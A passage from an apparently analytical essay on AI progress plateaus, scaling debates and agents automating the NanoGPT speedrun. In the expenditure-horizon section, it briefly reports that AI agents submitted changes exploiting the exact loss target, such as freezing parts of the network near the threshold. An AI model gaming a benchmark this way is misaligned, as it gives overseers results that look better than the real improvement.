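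Ruthenis answered that the best technology for a job often doesn't develop from the one it replaces. Cars, for example, came from work on engines and vehicles, not on horses. He expected human-level AI to come from a line of research that is now out of favour. Kwa agreed that a new technology can have separate origins, but argued that performance still improves gradually. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and before good refrigerators there were bad ones that contaminated the ice with ammonia.

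Ruthenis then offered a guess that reconciles the two positions. A new approach starts out much worse, a few people work on it anyway, and everyone else switches once it is slightly better than the old one. Invented scores show the effect:

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 48 | 62 |
| 3 | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| 4 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| 5 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

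The best score rises by exactly two points a year, even though the old method has stalled and the new one has nothing in common with it. Machine translation followed much the same pattern between 2014 and 2016.

So smooth improvement in performance is poor evidence that designs changed smoothly too. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support both views. Most innovations were small, as Kwa said, and the transformer's steeper scaling law is the change of slope he described. But the small innovations together contributed little compared with one change of architecture, which fits Ruthenis's view better. A smooth curve up to 2026 doesn't show whether the next few years of improvement will come from refining the current design or from a project that still scores 35.

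### Did scaling hit a wall?

The psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The claim became widespread in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall". Apart from Sutskever's statement, the evidence came mostly from unnamed employees describing unpublished results.

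GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. Carlini wrote two weeks later that it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark, and took this as a possible sign that brute force was reaching its limits. On Epoch's index, however, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 11 points above GPT-4 and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. It looked weak because o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

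On this measure, scaling up pretraining still worked, but another method had overtaken it. DeepSeek, for example, made R1 by rewarding an existing language model for right answers to hard problems. Carlini, whose forecasts had wide error bars in both directions, pointed out in March 2025 that people had been saying only six months earlier, before o1, o3 and R1 appeared, that language models were on a plateau. Epoch can't say whether the older trend would have continued, because it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

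The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 researchers, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level general intelligence. This is the best-known survey on the question, but it didn't ask how steady progress had been. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result in early 2025, alongside complaints that benchmark scores had plateaued and that GPT-5 had never appeared. But an approach that is a dead end for human-level intelligence can still improve steadily, as chess programs did. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to organise the report, came closer to describing a stall when he said that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". They were certainly expensive, but it is less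 certain that they were incremental.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Yet its score was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line. (The score is 150 by definition, but the line isn't defined to pass through it.) GPT-5 scored only 3 points higher than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came in about a dozen steps, so nobody experienced it as one leap.

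The record rose another 12 points in the ten months to June 2026. Anyone who predicted in late 2024 that general capability scores would stop rising was wrong.

### The sceptics' case in late 2026

Sceptics now have better arguments than flat benchmark scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI systems are impressive but disputes that the famous charts describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, he compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the companies' systems can handle only much shorter tasks in research. He also finds that, from June to October, the horizon at which OpenAI's systems succeed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecast.

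Naam's explanation is that test designers choose tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Kwa had conceded in 2025 that this was a big limitation of METR's work. It is a strong objection to reading the charts as measures of usefulness, but weaker evidence of a slowdown. Four or five months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic.

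An average can also hide abilities that lag behind. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to learn from experience. In late 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

A Stanford panel that reviews the state of AI every few years went further. Constantin's summary of its view, *Stanford AI100 report* (10 November 2026), says that scaling is hitting limits and AI "is not yet paying its way". These claims are partly separate, because scores can keep rising while the returns fail to cover the cost. But a shortage of money would then slow the growth in compute that the gains depend on.

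*Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers.

The same December article reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and that both it and OpenAI are calling for slower development on safety grounds. If the index flattens in 2027, the chart alone won't show whether researchers ran out of ideas, companies ran out of money, or developers decided to wait.

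## Does automated research avoid stalls?

Stalls last longer when every trial takes up a researcher's time. AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and decide what to try next, now do some of this work. An agent can run hundreds of experiments a day, so it should get across a plateau faster than a person can. We can check this against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people and agents have worked on the same problem and every improvement is on record.

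### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

Contestants race to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on a sample of web text falls to 3.28. They can change almost anything about the model and its training, and each record becomes the starting point for the next.

| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
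| July 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Three months later | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contestant, lists 16 changes that ended the pause of 2025. The contestant roughly estimates that none saved more than about four seconds. Some changed the training data, such as giving each processor the openings of at least 16 different documents at every step, which saved about three seconds. Others changed the model, such as increasing how far back in the text it could use information as training went on. The rest were engineering, including a faster library for calculating attention.

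One change resembles the two-choice trap. A contestant removed part of the network's first layer and added some training steps to make up for it. The removal alone would probably have left the model short of the target, and the extra steps alone would only have lengthened training, but together they saved about 1.5 seconds. Another change, which came from an AI system built by the company Hiverge, made the model worse early in training but better at the end, so anyone who judged it by a shortened run would have rejected it.

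Improvements were evidently still within reach during the pause, although a reader commented that people had thought the contest was saturated after its 15-fold improvement. The person who found most of the new changes had been studying language models in their spare time for six months and described the ideas as "pretty surface level".

### Where the records came from

In April 2026 METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, published an analysis of 77 records set by 36 contributors. A researcher there used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to help grade each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Changing a setting or installing a newer library counted as shallow. A moderate change took some expertise, a deep one was new or far from obvious, and a breakthrough was a new method that others widely adopted.

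All the changes together made training 31 times as fast, and the shallow and moderate ones alone made it about 21 times as fast. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the optimiser Muon, but inventions have accounted for a third of the records since January 2025.

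This may explain why progress slowed at the beginning of 2025. The contest had started with a stock of ideas that other researchers had already developed, and contestants had used up much of it. METR later estimated that each 1 per cent of speed-up took $200 worth of contestants' labour before about January 2025 and $2,500 worth afterwards. The number of people involved may also have mattered. Ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 account for 90 per cent of the speed-up, so the record could easily go unbroken for a few months if several of them were busy.

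METR's first analysis found four records credited partly to AI agents, all from late 2025 or early 2026. None was deep, and none was an invention. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. But four records are too few to compare agents with humans, and a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. The history also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much work the agents needed for each success.

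### Ten thousand runs

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether early agents could reproduce 19 of the human contestants' records. Some agents got no help, while others got hints ranging from an outline of the code to a short paper describing the improvement. Across 6,840 runs with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

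By May 2026 agents could set records. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave two agents its idle processors for two weeks. One used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They worked on a version of the contest in which the model and data are fixed. Contestants change the optimiser and its settings to try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 runs, Claude's best recipe took 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

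Running that many trials would greatly shorten a search without a gradient. In Fisher's model, a search that would take more than 90 years at one trial a day would take about seven weeks at the agents' pace.

But the agents could read other contestants' public submissions, and Claude built its record around Contra-Muon, an optimiser that a human contestant had published. Claude found Contra-Muon only because the researchers had to restart the agent after it stopped working. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The researchers also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

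The agents' mistakes would be familiar to human researchers. They sometimes tried a new optimiser without first adjusting the step size, got a poor result and dropped the idea. They also kept adding parts to their recipes and rarely tried taking any out. One thorough round of removals saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's final lead over the human record.

### Without the internet

Agents might do much worse if they couldn't look up other people's work. NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, gave agents about 2.7 days and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the agents recovered less than 10 per cent of what human contestants had achieved in five months.

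Prime Intellect's own August experiment covered 18 models and lasted longer. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, again without the internet. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600, although the organisers hadn't yet accepted it. These are some of the best runs:

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
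| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read the human submissions. It also had far more time then, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the objection that the May results depended heavily on copying. Fable 5's result is harder to dismiss as copying. Its training data surely included many of the relevant papers, but it still had to choose among their methods and get them to work together.

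The better models ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker ones rejected a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or took their own programming errors as evidence that a method didn't work. The stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were "individually worse but jointly better".

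So an agent can get out of the two-choice trap by deliberately looking for pairs, at least when each trial takes little compute. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones. The ranking is also uncertain, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day.

### What $10,000 buys

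An agent's record doesn't show whether a person could have found the same thing for less money. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Suppose a person achieves a 1 per cent improvement for every $2,500 spent, while an agent achieves 1 per cent with its first $500 and nothing after that. The person catches up at $2,500, so that is the agent's horizon.

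Running the agent again for another $500 may not produce another 1 per cent. METR compares the problem to picking apples. If the agent can reach only the low branches, a second agent of the same kind will find them already bare, while a person who can reach higher can keep picking.

METR let six models work on the March 2026 speedrun record, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

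These figures depend heavily on how long people take to make progress. METR estimated that 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's reading of the code. The estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
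|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Several of the other changes were tricks that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

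Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, which gave each agent 32 processors to use at any time. The two human contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on processors across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. People seem to have made up for running fewer trials by thinking longer about each one.

Another automated system may have found more. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that a system from the company Recursive cut the training time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, nearly 3 per cent. The report doesn't show whether a person could have done it more cheaply.

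### More trials or more variety?

Some automated systems pursue several approaches at once. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, maintains a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of them, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps promising programs of different kinds for later rewrites. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

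These problems suit automated search because checking an answer is quick and exact. In one of them, the aim is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes how an agent built on Claude improved the best total for 27 circles from 2.68535 to 2.68598. The gain is only 0.023 per cent, but the old record had stood since 2011 and a separate program can confirm the new one in a fraction of a second. Here, at least, automated search ended a long pause. (Nobody knows how hard people had been trying in the meantime.)

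As with the train timetable, changing the kind of step an agent takes can help more than a cleverer search procedure. In 2025 Edan Toledo and colleagues at Meta tested agents on past machine-learning competitions, using several ways of choosing which program to improve next. With the editing steps of an earlier agent, the more sophisticated methods brought little benefit. With better steps for drafting, repairing and improving programs, the share of attempts good enough for a medal rose from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent.

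Another group at Meta found that agents starting with a wider range of ideas tended to do better in such competitions, and that results got worse when the researchers deliberately narrowed the range. In a small test with ten repeats, Saponati (2026), in *research loops*, found that some agents beat a program that chose settings at random.

Human groups need to balance exploring and refining, and agents may find this harder because copies of one model share the same training. Even the 18 different models in Prime Intellect's August experiment mostly found the same ideas. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a way off a plateau, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If they all try the same things, they succeed or fail together, and the group's chance of success is still only 1 per cent.

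### Inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe much larger research programmes than the speedrun, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures, several of which METR has collected. Anthropic staff who used the model Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic reported eight times as many lines of code merged into its software. A METR study of self-reported productivity found an increase of about two times. Both reports urge caution, and more code may not speed up research if experiments still have to wait for processors. Only 4 of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months' work on the tools around it.

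In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

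A small outside test suggests that agents can carry out experiments without reaching sound conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but these questions had no numerical target like the loss of 3.28, so the agents couldn't check within minutes whether they were on the right track.

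### Can the process speed itself up?

If AI systems improve AI research, the improved systems might do the next round faster. Whether this continues depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. METR uses a simple model from the economist Charles Jones, in which

growth rate of A = R/Aᵝ.

A is the efficiency of the technology, R is the research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is 0, constant effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep that percentage constant.

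METR found that the human cost of a 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That implies a β close to 0, though METR doubts it would hold over a wider range. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that R rises in proportion to A. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes as follows:

| β | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
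| 0 | Doubles |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 2 | Halves |

With β below 1, progress accelerates. With β above 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better.

The weak point is the assumption that research effort rises with A. If experiments account for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost, as in METR's runs, making the agents' thinking free would pay for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments on the same budget. Better agents could still choose experiments more wisely, as Fable 5 did. In the speedrun, progress also makes experiments cheaper, since a full training run that once took 45 minutes now takes less than a minute and a half.

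At the frontier, developers have mostly used such savings to train larger models, so their biggest experiments are still expensive. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* calls the speedrun a "model organism" for studying algorithmic progress, but warns that the speedrun misses effects that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past gains in efficiency to those effects. Muon did carry over from the speedrun to large models, so small trials can lead to useful discoveries. But METR points out that developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on training. At $1 million each, the 10,000 runs that Prime Intellect's agents did in two weeks would cost $10 billion.
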